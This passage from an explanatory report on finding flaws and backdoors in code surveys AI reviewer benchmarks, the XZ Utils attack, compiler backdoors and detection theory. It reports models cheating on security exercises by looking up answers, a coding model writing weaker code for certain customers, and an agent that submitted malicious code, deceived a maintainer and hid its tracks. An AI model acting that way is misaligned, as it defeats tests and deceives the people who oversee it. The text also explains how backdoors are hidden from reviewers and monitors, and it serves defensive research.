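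| Model | Found and fixed some flaw | Fixed the flaw on record |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 65.9% | 22.2% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 43.8% | 20.5% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 37.9% | 15.7% |
| Claude Opus 4.6, no spending limit | 62.6% | 26.2% |

When the researchers supplied the crashing input, the same models fixed 83 to 87 percent of the flaws, so the hard part was finding them.

The difference between the two columns shows how many flaws these projects contain. GPT-5.4 found and fixed a flaw in two-thirds of the tasks, but in most of those it wasn't the one the researchers had recorded. A benchmark that counted only recorded flaws would score these discoveries as failures, while one that counted any crash would overstate the chance of finding a particular flaw. The second column probably understates recall, since an agent needed only one flaw to complete the task. Shi and colleagues suggest asking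 agents to find as many as they can.

Recall also depends on the review's budget. In an earlier round of the same tests, Claude Opus 4.5 succeeded in 0.4 percent of tasks with a budget of $1, 19.2 percent with $10 and 34.1 percent without a limit. A recall figure published without the budget is therefore hard to apply to another review.

Both benchmarks use crashes to decide whether an agent has succeeded. This makes scoring automatic, but it restricts the tests to memory errors and similar faults. The flaws come from a Google service that runs fuzzers on open-source projects, so they are also flaws a fuzzer could reach. Neither `read_note` nor `may_open` could appear in such a test.

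### Remembered and looked-up answers

As with Anthropic's 21 bugs, a model may remember some of these flaws from its training. Shi and colleagues checked for this in two models by comparing their success on flaws disclosed before and after each model's training data ends. Claude Opus 4.5, without a spending limit, succeeded on 34.2 percent of the earlier flaws and 34.8 percent of the later ones, so memory doesn't seem to have helped it. GPT-5.2's success rate fell from 21.7 to 13.0 percent. That drop could be chance, but it is large enough that memory could also have played a part.

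An agent with Internet access can look up the answer. In *Every Model Cheats*, Kouremetis (2026) examined 1,518 attempts by 22 models at 23 security exercises. Under ordinary instructions, 37.1 percent of the successes involved cheating, such as searching for a published solution or reading the file that held the answer. The average success rate was 41.5 percent counting those successes and 26.1 percent excluding them. Explicit warnings reduced the cheating but didn't end it, so anyone measuring recall should block the agent's access to the answers rather than rely on instructions.

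Private tests avoid the problem as long as they stay private. *Which AI models can find and prove real vulnerabilities?* (2026) uses 100 unpublished web applications and interfaces that BB Arena built with flaws from its own research. In November 2026, the best model, Claude Opus 5, solved 22 of them. The gap between this result and 98.5 percent exaggerates the effect of memory, though, because BB Arena gives the agent no source code or description and requires it to complete a chain of four steps.

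### What little overlap implies

All of these tests estimate recall on other code. A judge can also estimate recall on the code at hand by having two reviewers search it separately and comparing what they find.

Ecologists use this method, called *capture-recapture*, to estimate how many fish are in a lake. They catch some fish, mark and release them, and later check what share of a second catch is marked. *Estimating Software Fault Content Before Coding* (Eick, Loader and colleagues, 1992) applied the method to software inspections.

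Suppose the first reviewer finds *n*<sub>1</sub> flaws, the second finds *n*<sub>2</sub>, and *m* flaws are on both lists. The second reviewer has found *m* of the first reviewer's *n*<sub>1</sub> flaws, so *m*/*n*<sub>1</sub> is an estimate of the second reviewer's recall. If the code contains *N* flaws in total, that recall is also *n*<sub>2</sub>/*N*. Setting the two equal gives:

*N* = *n*<sub>1</sub> × *n*<sub>2</sub> / *m*

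If one reviewer finds 20 flaws, the other finds 15, and 12 of these are the same, the estimated total is 25. Together they have found 23, so about two remain. If only three are the same, the estimated total is 100. They have found 32, so about 68 remain. The smaller overlap suggests that the reviewers missed far more flaws in the second case, even though they also found more.

The formula depends on four assumptions:

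- The code stays the same between the two searches.
- The reviewers work independently, so one finding a flaw doesn't make the other more or less likely to find it.
- Each reviewer is equally likely to find any of the flaws.
- Every finding is real, and the judge can tell when two reports describe the same flaw.

CyberGym tested the same agent with GPT-4.1 and with GPT-5 on 431 projects, without giving it descriptions of any flaws. GPT-4.1 found seven confirmed new vulnerabilities and GPT-5 found 22, with four in common. The formula gives an estimated total of 7 × 22 / 4, or about 38. Together the two models found 25, which leaves roughly 13 that both missed. The estimate is very rough because the numbers are so small. With one more shared flaw the total would be 31, and with one fewer it would be 51.

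Echo, the company that compiled the severity data on Anthropic's scan, also compared three models on three popular open-source libraries, running each model once per library. Smith (2026), in *Three AI Models Scanned the Same Code. Their Bug Lists Barely Overlapped*, reports 121 distinct findings. One model alone found 100 of them, two models found 20, and all three found only one. In a version of the method for several reviewers, developed by the statistician Anne Chao, the number missed by all three is estimated from the number found once, *f*<sub>1</sub>, and the number found twice, *f*<sub>2</sub>:

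missed = *f*<sub>1</sub><sup>2</sup> / (3 × *f*<sub>2</sub>) = 100<sup>2</sup> / 60 ≈ 167

That would make 288 flaws in total, of which the three models together found 42 percent and a typical model found about 17 percent. If the models were independent and equally good, the expected number of flaws found by all three would be 1.3, which is consistent with the actual number, one.

Echo tried to exploit the 55 of the 121 findings that the models had rated High or Critical, and 13 didn't work at all. False alarms like these inflate the estimate because two reviewers seldom make the same one. If all 13 came from single models, removing them lowers the estimated total from 288 to about 234. The small overlap may also reflect luck as much as different abilities, because each model ran only once. A second run of the same model might have found many new flaws too.

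Deciding which reports describe the same flaw can matter even more. Google's BigSleep and Fuzzilli found 45 and 37 vulnerabilities respectively, and Groß gave two figures for the overlap, 25 percent and 60 percent. The first implies about 100 vulnerabilities in total, and the second about 54.

When the other assumptions fail, the estimate is usually too low instead. Reviewers tend to find the same easy flaws and miss the same hard ones, so their lists overlap too much. Two models trained on similar data are also likely to miss the same flaws, which has the same effect. Briand, El Emam and colleagues tested these methods on real inspections in *A Comprehensive Evaluation of Capture-Recapture Models for Estimating Software Defect Content* (2000). With too few reviewers, no version was accurate enough, and some estimates were far too low.

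A judge can therefore take a small overlap between confirmed findings as a strong warning that many flaws remain, but a large overlap is only weak reassurance, because flaws that neither reviewer can recognise don't affect the calculation. If two reviewers found the same 20 ordinary bugs and both overlooked a well-disguised backdoor, the formula would put the number of missed flaws at zero.

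## Looking for a backdoor someone has hidden

A reviewer's recall is an average over many flaws, so it may not indicate the chance of finding a backdoor. Ordinary mistakes occur throughout a program, and a reviewer that reads nine-tenths of the code well should notice roughly nine-tenths of them. But someone hiding a backdoor chooses where to put it, and if they know which tenth nobody reads, they can put it there.

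Someone hiding a backdoor can also choose a flaw that looks like a mistake, such as the missing bounds check in `read_note`. A judge who suspects a backdoor therefore has to look where reviewers seldom do, and usually needs evidence from outside the code to tell sabotage from carelessness.

### How someone put a backdoor into XZ Utils

XZ Utils is a set of free tools for compressing data, and many programs use its library, liblzma. *Human-Certified Module Repositories for the AI Age* (Enyedi, 2026) cites a count of nearly 30,000 packages in Debian and Ubuntu, two versions of Linux, that depend on it directly or through other packages. Yet for years one volunteer did most of the maintenance.

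In late 2021, a contributor using the name Jia Tan began sending useful patches. Other accounts, which may have belonged to the same attacker, complained about slow progress and urged the volunteer to accept help. *Timeline of the xz open source attack* (2024) describes Jia Tan as working diligently and effectively for more than two years. The project eventually let Jia Tan change the code directly, and later made Jia Tan a maintainer who could publish new releases.

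The backdoor appeared in version 5.6.0, in February 2024. Patrakov (2024) noted on a security mailing list that most of it was in two of the project's test files. Developers need odd and damaged compressed files to test how a compression tool handles them, so nobody expects such files to be readable. Yan, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *An LLM-based Quantitative Framework for Evaluating High-Stealthy Backdoor Risks*, point out that a change to a binary file doesn't produce a readable list of differences, which makes a thorough review nearly impossible.

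Test files do nothing by themselves, so additions to the build scripts extracted the hidden code from them and put it into the finished library. Andres Freund, the developer who discovered the backdoor, reported that one part of it was only in the release archives, the packaged source code that Linux distributions download (*backdoor in upstream xz/liblzma leading to ssh server compromise*, 2024). Someone who read the entire public repository would not have seen that part.

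On some Linux systems, the program that handles remote logins loads liblzma. Once loaded, the backdoor checked the start of a connection for hidden commands, which the attacker could have used to take control of the machine.

Freund found the backdoor by chance. He noticed that remote logins on a test version of Debian were using a lot of processor time and taking about half a second longer than before, and that a memory-checking tool was reporting errors. He traced both problems to liblzma. At first he thought someone had tampered with Debian's copy, but then he found the backdoor in the project's own releases. He published the discovery on 29 March 2024, before the affected versions had reached most users. The Intercept (2024) credits the discovery with averting a large-scale security catastrophe.

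Relying on that kind of luck again would be risky. A more efficient backdoor would not have slowed the logins, and few people investigate a delay of half a second.

Reviewers still neglect test files, where the attacker hid the backdoor. Projects that merge some of AI agents' changes without review do so far more often for tests than for bug fixes. That policy makes sense if the worst a bad test can do is fail to catch a bug, but less so if the build scripts can read the test files.

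Checking the author's record would not have helped either, because the XZ attacker had spent two years building a good one. Yan and colleagues cite this as evidence that reputation scores are easy to manipulate, and propose rating the project instead of the person. They ask how many important packages depend on it, how many unreadable files it contains, how strictly it reviews changes, and how much work a newcomer must do before gaining control. A language model helps with the parts that need judgment, such as whether the description of a change matches what the change does. In the 66 important Debian packages they rated, the most common weakness was in how projects reviewed changes and granted control. The rating can't show whether a package contains a backdoor, but it can help a judge decide which packages to examine closely.

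### Source code, compilers and what actually runs

XZ is an example of harmless-looking source code that produces a harmful program. Ken Thompson, one of the creators of the Unix operating system, described a more extreme case involving compilers in his 1984 lecture *Reflections on Trusting Trust*.

Suppose the locker service is written in a compiled language, and its source code doesn't contain the third comparison. A dishonest compiler could recognise `may_open` and add the comparison while compiling it. Reading the source of `may_open` wouldn't reveal the backdoor, but reading the compiler's source would, because the code that adds the comparison would be there.

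Thompson's next step removes that evidence too. People usually compile a new version of a compiler with the old one. The dishonest compiler could also recognise its own source code and add both tricks to the new version. The attacker can then delete every trace from the compiler's source. Each compiler still adds the backdoor to the next one, although no source file contains it. Thompson concluded: "You can't trust code that you did not totally create yourself."

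David A. Wheeler worked out a reply, which he published in 2005 as *Countering Trusting Trust through Diverse Double-Compiling*. It uses a second, independent compiler to test the suspect one:

1. Compile the suspect compiler's source code with the independent compiler. The result is a new compiler, whose machine instructions will differ from the suspect's because the two compilers translate differently. It should nevertheless behave as the source code prescribes.
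2. Use this new compiler to compile the same source code again.
3. Have the suspect compiler compile that source code too.
4. Compare the outputs of steps 2 and 3, bit by bit.

If the suspect compiler adds nothing secret, both outputs come from compilers that follow the same source code, so they should be identical. If it does add something, the output of step 3 will contain the addition and the output of step 2 will not. Wheeler later tried the method on several compilers, including one with a backdoor of Thompson's kind, and the method exposed it.

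The method needs compilers that always produce the same output from the same input, because otherwise harmless differences such as a date stamp will spoil the comparison. It also assumes that the independent compiler doesn't contain the same backdoor, though that compiler may be untrustworthy in other ways. An attacker would have to corrupt both compilers to defeat the test. A match shows only that the suspect compiler corresponds to its source code, so somebody still has to read that code.

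Building XZ with two compilers would not have exposed its backdoor, because both would have followed the instructions in the tampered release archive and built the backdoor into the library. Comparing the archive with the public repository could have revealed the extra build instructions, although release archives often contain legitimate extra files. The remaining option is to examine the finished library, since that is what computers will run.

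### Comparing an update with the previous version

A finished library contains no comments and often no meaningful names, and reading all of it can take an expert weeks. But a judge who already trusts the previous version needs to read only what has changed. Udeshi, Putrevu and colleagues (2025), in *Binary Diff Summarization Using Large Language Models*, built a system that does this in four steps:

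1. A tool translates both versions back into something resembling source code and lists the functions that someone added, changed or deleted.
2. A language model summarises each of these functions, starting with the ones that don't call any others, so that it can use their summaries when it reaches the functions that do.
3. The model rates how sensitive each function is.
4. A model reads the summaries of the highest-rated functions and decides whether the update is malicious or benign.

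The rating combines five judgments, each of them "none", "low", "medium" or "high". Two concern what the function does (*B*), such as starting another program, and what it touches (*R*), such as system files or the network. The others concern the harm it could do to confidentiality (*C*), integrity (*I*) and availability (*A*). Each judgment becomes a number between 0 and 0.6, and the score is:

*S* = 1 − (1 − *B*)(1 − *R*)

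*M* = 1 − (1 − *C*)(1 − *I*)(1 − *A*)

score = 5.3*S* + 6.1*M*, rounded up to one decimal place, or 0 if *M* is 0

A function that sends a password file over the network might get "high" for *B*, *R* and *C* (0.6, 0.6 and 0.56) and "none" for the other two. Then *S* is 0.84, *M* is 0.56 and the score is 7.9 out of 10. Ordinary functions in the study typically scored 4 or less.

Udeshi and colleagues tried the system on XZ, comparing version 5.6.0 with the earlier version 5.4.7. The two libraries differed in 79 functions. GPT-5 and the smaller GPT-5 mini each rated all 79, and both ranked the functions that carried the backdoor in their top five. GPT-5 gave those functions the highest scores, while GPT-5 mini generally scored them lower. Each model then gave a verdict on both sets of summaries.

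| Who wrote the summaries | GPT-5's verdict | GPT-5 mini's verdict |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | malicious | malicious |
| GPT-5 mini | malicious | benign |

GPT-5 mini classified the update as benign when given its own summaries, but as malicious when given GPT-5's, which described the new behaviour as "atypical for liblzma". This is an encouraging result for a weak judge, because a better description of the same functions was enough to correct the verdict. But it is only one case, and the XZ backdoor had been famous for more than a year, so the models' training data might have included it.

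For a larger test, Udeshi and colleagues used 98 real updates to six open-source programs. They planted a different piece of malware in each of three copies of every update, which gave them 98 clean updates and 294 malicious ones. In its best set-up, GPT-5 mini had a precision of 98 percent and a recall of 64 percent. GPT-5 was too expensive to run on the whole collection.

The precision would be much lower in ordinary use, because three-quarters of the updates in the test were malicious. The figures imply about 188 correct alarms and four false ones, so the system raised a false alarm for roughly 4 percent of the clean updates. If only one update in 1,000 were malicious, it would raise about 39 false alarms per 1,000 updates and catch the malicious one 64 percent of the time, so about one alarm in 60 would be real.

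The planted malware also suited this scoring. One piece encrypted the user's files, another gave an outsider remote control, and the last attacked other computers, all of which involve files or the network. The third comparison in `may_open` involves neither, so the function might score much the same with or without it. To object to that comparison, a reviewer has to know who should be able to open a locker.

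### BinaryAudit

A judge may also receive a program with no earlier version to compare it with. BinaryAudit, a benchmark from the software company Quesma, tests whether AI agents can find a backdoor in a single compiled program. Grabowski, Strzaliński and colleagues (2026) built it with Michał Kowalczyk, a specialist in taking compiled programs apart, and describe it in *We hid backdoors in ~40 MB binaries*. They planted backdoors in open-source network software, such as a web server and a remote-login program, then compiled it. The agents received the compiled program and free tools for analysing it, but no source code. In most tasks, they had to say whether there was a backdoor and, if so, give the location of the function containing it.

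In the first results, published in February 2026, Claude Opus 4.6 found the most backdoors, 49 percent. Gemini 3 Pro found 44 percent and Claude Opus 4.5 found 37 percent. On clean programs, the models reported a nonexistent backdoor or other problem 28 percent of the time.

Claude Opus 4.5 found one backdoor, hidden in a web server, in about five minutes. It first searched the server's files for suspicious words and found none. It then listed the outside functions that each file used, which showed that one library could run system commands. The model traced this to a function that ran whatever command a visitor's request contained, and checked that the server called that function.

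Claude Opus 4.6 failed on a similar backdoor in dnsmasq, a program that assigns addresses to the computers on a network. It found the right function and saw that the function ran a system command, but assumed this was part of dnsmasq's legitimate feature for running scripts. It never checked where the command came from, which was a message that any computer on the network could send. Like the gpt-oss judge that imagined a special case for *n* = 0, the model had the decisive evidence but relied on a plausible assumption.

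The false alarms could be just as detailed. Gemini 3 Pro reported that one program would run any text a user supplied with a certain option, and it cited specific places in the code. The program actually treated that text as a number and never ran it.

A judge can often expose this kind of error without reading any machine instructions, because a claimed backdoor can be tested by trying its trigger. If a reviewer claims that 7305918264401127 opens every locker, the judge can type it into a test copy. Gemini's claim would have failed the same kind of test in a sandbox. But a reviewer may find suspicious code and be unable to work out the trigger, in which case the judge can only assess the reviewer's argument.

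The rankings in Quesma's *Can AI find backdoors in raw machine code?* changed as more models were added. It now covers 33 tasks and 26 models, and shows that models with similar detection rates can have very different false alarm rates. Gemini 3.1 Pro matched Claude Opus 4.6's detection rate of 49 percent and raised false alarms on 17 percent of clean programs. GPT-5.2-Codex, at its highest setting, had a detection rate of 46 percent and raised no false alarms.

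For most purposes the second result is much better. Someone who scanned 100,000 clean programs with a false-alarm rate of 17 percent would have 17,000 false reports to check. Grabowski and colleagues think a practical tool needs a rate below 0.001 percent, or one false report in that scan. The benchmark is too small to show that any model achieves this. Even if a model raised no false alarms in 30 clean runs, its true rate could still be about 10 percent.

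Newer models didn't always score higher. GPT-5.4 found 18 percent at its highest setting and 2 percent at its ordinary one, although it led the tests of finding and fixing flaws in whole projects. So the scores probably depend on more than the ability to read a program. The leading models in the ranking date from February 2026 or earlier, so the strongest models of late 2026 may do considerably better.

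The tasks were arguably too easy to represent a real attack. Grabowski and colleagues acknowledge that the backdoors weren't sophisticated, that they made little effort to disguise them, and that a skilled person could find them relatively easily. They conclude that agents that miss half of such backdoors aren't ready to be anyone's only defence. They still see a use for the agents, because a developer with no experience of machine code can now get a first opinion on a suspicious program. But a clean report is limited evidence that a program is safe, because 49 percent recall on barely disguised backdoors is a poor guide to how well agents would detect one like XZ's, and some backdoors may be impossible to detect even in theory.

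### When the flaw depends on the customer

A judge who finds a flaw may still be unable to tell whether it is a backdoor, and sometimes no single program contains the evidence. *Chinese AI Writes Weaker Code for Beijing’s Adversaries. We Fixed It* (Luria, October 2026) reports an experiment with Qwen3-Coder, a coding model from the Chinese company Alibaba. Luria's company, Hirundo, fixes models for organisations that run them and has published a modified version of Qwen3-Coder.

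Hirundo repeatedly asked the model for the same web service, in which users sign up, log in and store a secret, changing only the phrase that named the customer. The model wrote 190 versions each for a US defence contractor, a Chinese defence contractor and a Hong Kong democracy group, and 380 for neutral customers. Hirundo ran ready-made attacks against every version and counted a service as hackable if at least one attack worked. It also had the model write a smaller set of versions with an added instruction to write secure code.

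*Measurements of censorship and code security gaps in China's open-weight Qwen models* (2026) gives the rates behind the three main findings.

| Comparison | Problem | First customer | Second customer |
|---|---|---|---|
| US contractor and Chinese contractor | Hackable | 70% | 59% |
| Hong Kong group and neutral customer | Any user can read everyone's secrets | nearly half | about a third |
| US contractor and neutral customer, with the security instruction | Hackable | 74% | 59% |

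Nobody could have discovered this bias by reviewing one service. Most of the services were hackable even when written for the Chinese contractor, so a flaw in one written for the US contractor is almost no evidence of bias. Such flaws were only about 1.2 times as likely in the US contractor's services (70% versus 59%). The US contractor had 133 hackable services, about 21 more than the Chinese contractor's rate would predict, but nobody can tell which 21, and each flaw on its own looks like an ordinary mistake by a small model.

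With ten services per customer, a tester would expect seven hackable ones against six, a difference too small to support any conclusion. Even 190 per customer is on the low side. With that many, a gap as large as the one between the two contractors would arise by chance 2 to 3 percent of the time even if the model treated them alike. A tester would need about 290 services per customer to have an 80 percent chance of detecting a real gap of this size at the usual standard of significance.

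The three findings are also limited to one model and one task, which Hirundo chose because it had shown the clearest gap in a small trial of 11. As of 1 November 2026, nobody outside the company appeared to have repeated the experiment. However, Luria cites two earlier reports of similar results. The security company CrowdStrike found that DeepSeek-R1 wrote vulnerable code 27.2 percent of the time when the request mentioned Tibet and 19 percent when it didn't. The consulting firm Booz Allen tested four Chinese coding models, and three of them produced weaker code when the prompt named the US government as the customer.

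Luria argues that the weakness is in the model's weights, the numbers that determine how it behaves. Hirundo ran its own copy of the model, so Alibaba could not have altered the answers. Hirundo then retrained the model to remove its alignment with the Chinese Communist Party, and the three gaps were no longer significant. But in another comparison, the retrained model still wrote significantly weaker code for the US contractor than for a neutral customer. The retraining may have removed only part of the effect, or the model may react to the type of organisation as well as its country.

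None of this shows that anyone intended the effect, as Hirundo acknowledges. Someone might have trained the model to sabotage certain customers, or training it to avoid certain political subjects might have made it worse at requests that mention them. Under Thomas and Francillon's definition, the developer has to know about a backdoor, so only the deliberate sabotage would be one.

A judge can rule on one of these services without settling whether a weakness is deliberate. `read_note` breaks the rule "Users can read only their own secrets", and a single request can show whether a service enforces that rule. Intent matters more for deciding what else to check. The judge can simply repair an accidental weakness, but a deliberate one is a reason to recheck everything the same model has written for that customer, including code that has already passed review.

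### An AI agent that submitted malicious code

In July 2026, an AI agent run by the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, tried to put malicious code into a public open-source project. According to AISI's *Incident Report*, the institute had given several models a hacking exercise on a simulated network. To see how much the models could do, it had left them connected to the Internet and switched off the developers' safeguards against hacking.

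AISI ran the exercise 122 times with seven models. In ten runs, agents went beyond the exercise and acted against real people or organisations. AISI counted 19 such actions, 17 by Anthropic's Mythos 5 and two by OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. In the most serious case, Mythos 5 submitted the malicious change, tried to deceive the project's maintainer into approving it, and tried to cover its tracks when someone objected. It was looking for a way to complete the exercise, and nobody had told it to deceive anyone.

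The maintainer recognised the code as malicious and refused it. A member of the public was also suspicious and opened it only in an isolated environment. Independently, a general security monitor at AISI flagged unusual data leaving a test system on the morning of 28 July, three days after the behaviour began. Staff who read through the agent's activity soon found the malicious change, and they stopped every run within an hour of the alert. AISI found no evidence of real harm but acknowledged that in several cases only human vigilance had prevented it.

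AISI had no monitor designed to watch the exercise as it ran. Ciaran Martin, the first head of the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, told Scientific American (*AI agents went rogue again*) that a lack of monitoring was the common failure in several recent incidents of this kind. As with XZ, a side effect on a machine alerted the insiders, this time its network traffic.

The agent's conduct is better evidence of intent than its code. A vulnerable change could be a mistake, but deceiving a reviewer and covering one's tracks are hard to do by accident. Even so, it isn't clear what the agent thought it was doing. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, replayed the situation in simulations. The model often reasoned, on invalid grounds, that the people it was targeting were part of the exercise. It also frequently attacked in situations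 where, if the researchers asked it directly, it said an attack would harm real people. Other companies' models behaved similarly.

This is a problem for a judge who hopes to determine an AI author's intent by reading its reasoning or asking it, because neither the reasoning nor the answer reliably matched what Mythos 5 did. Järviniemi and colleagues recommend that testers treat such behaviour as important evidence of a failure even when the model's reasoning describes the situation as simulated.

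### The unexplained numbers in US cryptography standards

Evidence from outside the code could also clear a suspicion of a backdoor. A long-running example concerns elliptic-curve cryptography, which many websites and programs use to prove who they are. It relies on a *curve*, an equation such as:

*y*<sup>2</sup> = *x*<sup>3</sup> − 3*x* + *b*

The arithmetic uses the remainders left after dividing by a large prime number. Nearly everyone uses one of a few standard curves, so a secret weakness in one of them would be extremely valuable to whoever knew about it.

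A US standard adopted in 2000 set the value of *b* for several curves using *seeds*, long numbers that the National Security Agency (NSA) supplied. A public formula scrambles each seed and turns the result into *b*, so anyone can confirm that *b* comes from the seed. Nobody can practically run the formula backwards, so the NSA could not have picked a convenient *b* first and then calculated a seed for it.

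But the NSA never explained how it chose the seeds. Suppose the agency knew of a secret weakness that affects one curve in a trillion. It could have tried seeds until one produced a weak curve, then published that seed, and the public check would still have succeeded. Like the fixed number in `may_open`, the seeds worked, but no one could explain why they had been chosen.

An NSA employee recalled that the seeds came from a joke phrase, and people trying to trace the seeds spent years guessing what it was. In 2023, the cryptography engineer Filippo Valsorda offered a reward for the phrase.

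The origin of the seeds could be hard to find but easy to check. Suppose they came from an ordinary random number generator that took its starting value from a computer's clock. Anyone who knew that value could run the same generator from it and see whether it produced the published seeds. Numbers that long would almost never match by coincidence.

Such an origin would make a backdoor much less plausible because it would leave so little choice of starting values. A clock that counts whole seconds produces only about 31.5 million of them in a year. An agency that tried them all would have had about one chance in 32,000 of finding a curve with a weakness that affects one curve in a trillion. To be reasonably sure of success, it would have needed a weakness that affects at least one curve in every few tens of millions, and outside cryptographers would have had to miss that weakness for more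 than 25 years.

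## What theory says about detecting backdoors

Anyone who reads `may_open` can see its secret number. A more skilled attacker might write the function so that no reader could find the number in a reasonable time. Whether that is possible in principle depends partly on when the defender has to decide.

A judge who inspects code before it runs must decide whether it contains a backdoor without knowing the trigger. A monitor that watches the running program has an easier task, because it only has to decide whether the current input is a trigger.

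### A game between an attacker and a defender

Christiano, Hilton and colleagues (2024), in *Backdoor defense, learnability and obfuscation*, studied the monitor's task. They had machine-learning models in mind, but their definition covers anything that gives yes-or-no answers, including a locker that opens for some codes and not for others. The game has five steps:

1. The attacker, who knows the defender's method, chooses an original function *f* from a class *F* of allowed functions. The attacker also decides how often each input occurs.
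2. Chance picks an input *x*\*, which becomes the trigger.
3. The attacker chooses a changed function *f*\* from the same class. It must give a different answer from *f* at the trigger, but the two may disagree on at most a small share *ε* of inputs.
4. A coin toss decides whether the defender receives *f* with a random input or *f*\* with the trigger.
5. The defender examines the function and the input, can see the function's answers on random inputs, and then accepts or rejects.

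The defender wins by accepting the original function or rejecting the changed one. The class *F* is *ε-defendable with confidence 1 − δ* if some method wins with at least that probability against every attacker:

P(defender wins) ≥ 1 − *δ*, whenever P(*f*\*(*x*) ≠ *f*(*x*)) ≤ *ε* and *f*\*(*x*\*) ≠ *f*(*x*\*)

Guessing wins half the time, so a confidence of 1/2 is worthless.

The defender's chances depend on the random choice in step 2. Suppose *F* contains the lockers that open for exactly one sixteen-digit code, and all codes are equally likely. The attacker picks a locker before the trigger is drawn at random, so the trigger almost certainly doesn't open it. To change the answer at the trigger, the attacker must switch to the locker that opens for that code. The defender can therefore reject whenever the incoming code opens the locker and almost never be wrong.

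If the attacker could see the trigger first, they could start with the locker that opens for it and switch to one with a different random code. Either way, the defender would receive a locker and a random code that doesn't open it, and could only guess whether the attacker had made the switch. The switch would remove an existing way in, leaving nothing unusual to notice.

### If computing time is unlimited

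For a defender with unlimited time, the outcome depends almost entirely on the *Vapnik–Chervonenkis (VC) dimension* of the class of functions. This is the size of the largest set of inputs on which functions in the class can produce every possible pattern of answers.

Lockers with exactly one code have a VC dimension of 1. For any single code, one locker in the class opens and others stay shut, but no locker opens for two codes, so the answers for a pair of codes are never both "yes". If lockers may have up to two codes, as `may_open` effectively allows, the VC dimension is 2. If they may open for any set of codes, it is 10<sup>16</sup>.

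Christiano and colleagues proved that the highest confidence a defender can reach is:

max(1/2, 1 − Θ(VC(*F*) × *ε*))

The symbol Θ means "up to a constant factor". The defender wins almost every time if *ε* is far below 1/VC(*F*), and may do no better than guessing if *ε* is well above it. *Backdoors as an analogy for deceptive alignment*, the Alignment Research Center's summary of its own work, states that a neural network's VC dimension is similar to its number of parameters. For a network with a billion parameters, a change that affects one input in a trillion would therefore be detectable in principle, while one that affects an input in a thousand might not be.

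Counterintuitively, a rarer backdoor is easier to detect, because the defender has already received the trigger and doesn't have to search for it, and a very small *ε* leaves the attacker with few functions to choose from.

Christiano and colleagues prove that defence is possible by having the defender predict the original function's output. The defender collects the given function's outputs on about 1/(5*ε*) random inputs. With a probability of at least 80 percent, the original and changed functions agree on all of these inputs. A learning method then uses the sample to predict the original function's output on the incoming input. The defender repeats this with fresh samples, takes a majority vote of the predictions, and rejects the input if the vote differs from the given function's output. With single-code lockers, nearly every sampled code fails to open the locker, so the vote is that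 the locker stays shut, and the defender rejects any code that opens it.

The proof that nobody can do much better uses a set of inputs on which every pattern of answers is possible. The attacker reverses the answer at one of these inputs. The new pattern is as plausible as the old one, so nobody can detect the change from the other answers.

### If computing time is limited

The learning method in that proof can take exponential time, which makes it impractical for large problems. A method is *efficient* if its running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the input's length *n*, such as *n*<sup>3</sup>, whereas exponential time grows like 2<sup>*n*</sup>.

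A class is *efficiently learnable* if an efficient method can use random examples of any function in it to produce a function that is very probably almost right. Every such class is also efficiently defendable, as long as the attacker changes the function on few enough inputs, because the defender can use this method in the same voting procedure.

Some classes of functions can be defended against backdoors even though they can't be learned. Christiano and colleagues consider a class of functions with random answers, in which each function may have one written exception, such as "but answer yes to 7305918264401127". Nobody can learn such a function from examples, because the answers follow no pattern, but the defender can read the exception and check whether it applies to the input. The proof assumes that every program has access to a shared source of random answers. The researchers conjecture,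 but have not proved, that an ordinary, efficiently computable class with the same property exists.

*Decision trees* are a more natural case in which defence is faster than learning. A decision tree asks a series of yes-or-no questions about the input and ends at a leaf, which holds the answer. If all inputs are equally likely, a leaf that takes 30 questions to reach receives about one input in a billion. In a tree with 1,000 leaves, fewer than one random input in a million can reach leaves that deep. An attacker who wants to change very few answers needs a deep leaf, so the defender only has to check whether the incoming input takes an unusually long path.

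Ordinary code can contain a similar clue. Customers often reach the line of `may_open` that opens a locker for its own code, but only the attacker would reach the line after the third comparison. A monitor that flags rarely used branches could catch the attacker when that line runs. Christiano and colleagues also give an example of a function for which this doesn't work, because the trigger causes no unusual step.

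### Code scrambled beyond understanding

*Obfuscation* means rewriting a program so that it does the same thing but is very hard to understand. The kind that matters here, *indistinguishability obfuscation*, guarantees that nobody can efficiently tell which of two programs an obfuscated version came from, provided the two are the same size and always behave identically. For example, one program might calculate 2 × (*x* + 1) and the other 2*x* + 2. The guarantee doesn't cover programs whose behavior differs on even one input.

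Christiano and colleagues proved that polynomial-size circuits are not efficiently defendable if efficient obfuscation of this kind and certain basic cryptographic tools exist. A circuit is a fixed arrangement of "and", "or" and "not" operations, and "polynomial-size" means that it isn't impractically large for its input. Any program that runs for a limited time on inputs of limited length can be turned into a circuit, so the result also applies to ordinary code.

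The original function in the proof is an obfuscated program whose answers look like random bits to anyone without a secret key. Suppose someone rewrites the program to store its answer at the trigger instead of calculating it. The program behaves as before, so the obfuscation hides the change. Now suppose they flip the stored bit. Nothing else in the program reveals what that bit should have been, so an efficient defender can detect this change only negligibly better than by guessing.

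A defender with unlimited time would still win, because the two functions do differ, though on only one input. The evidence is in the code but takes too long to extract. This limit differs from Rice's theorem, which rules out a perfect checker for all programs, even one with unlimited time.

Similarly, *On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment* (Ball, 2025) shows that for some language models, no efficient filter can separate harmful prompts from harmless ones.

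Nobody can yet obfuscate a real program in this way with a practical amount of computation. According to *A quantum algorithm for one-shot signatures* (2026), one early family of methods turned a program of size *s* into one of about *s*<sup>10.92</sup>, later reduced to *s*<sup>5</sup>, which is still a million billion when *s* is 1,000. Program size grows much more slowly with newer methods in theory, but Mukhopadhyay (2025) writes that practical ones have remained out of reach. PSE's *Machina iO* describes an engineering project whose goals for 2026 include obfuscation for 64 bits or more, and a single sixteen-digit locker code already takes 54 bits. It is also unknown whether any such method could withstand quantum computers. Branco, Jain and Srinivasan (2025) note that many of the candidates rest on assumptions that researchers have since broken.

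### Inspecting a model beforehand

These theorems all concern detecting a trigger once the model has received it as input. Christiano and colleagues chose that task because earlier work had shown that finding a backdoor by inspecting the model beforehand can be infeasible, even when the inspector sees the whole model.

*Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of a bank that hires an outside firm to train a model for approving loans. The firm wants to be able to get any application approved by making small changes to it, and the paper describes two kinds of backdoor that would let it do so.

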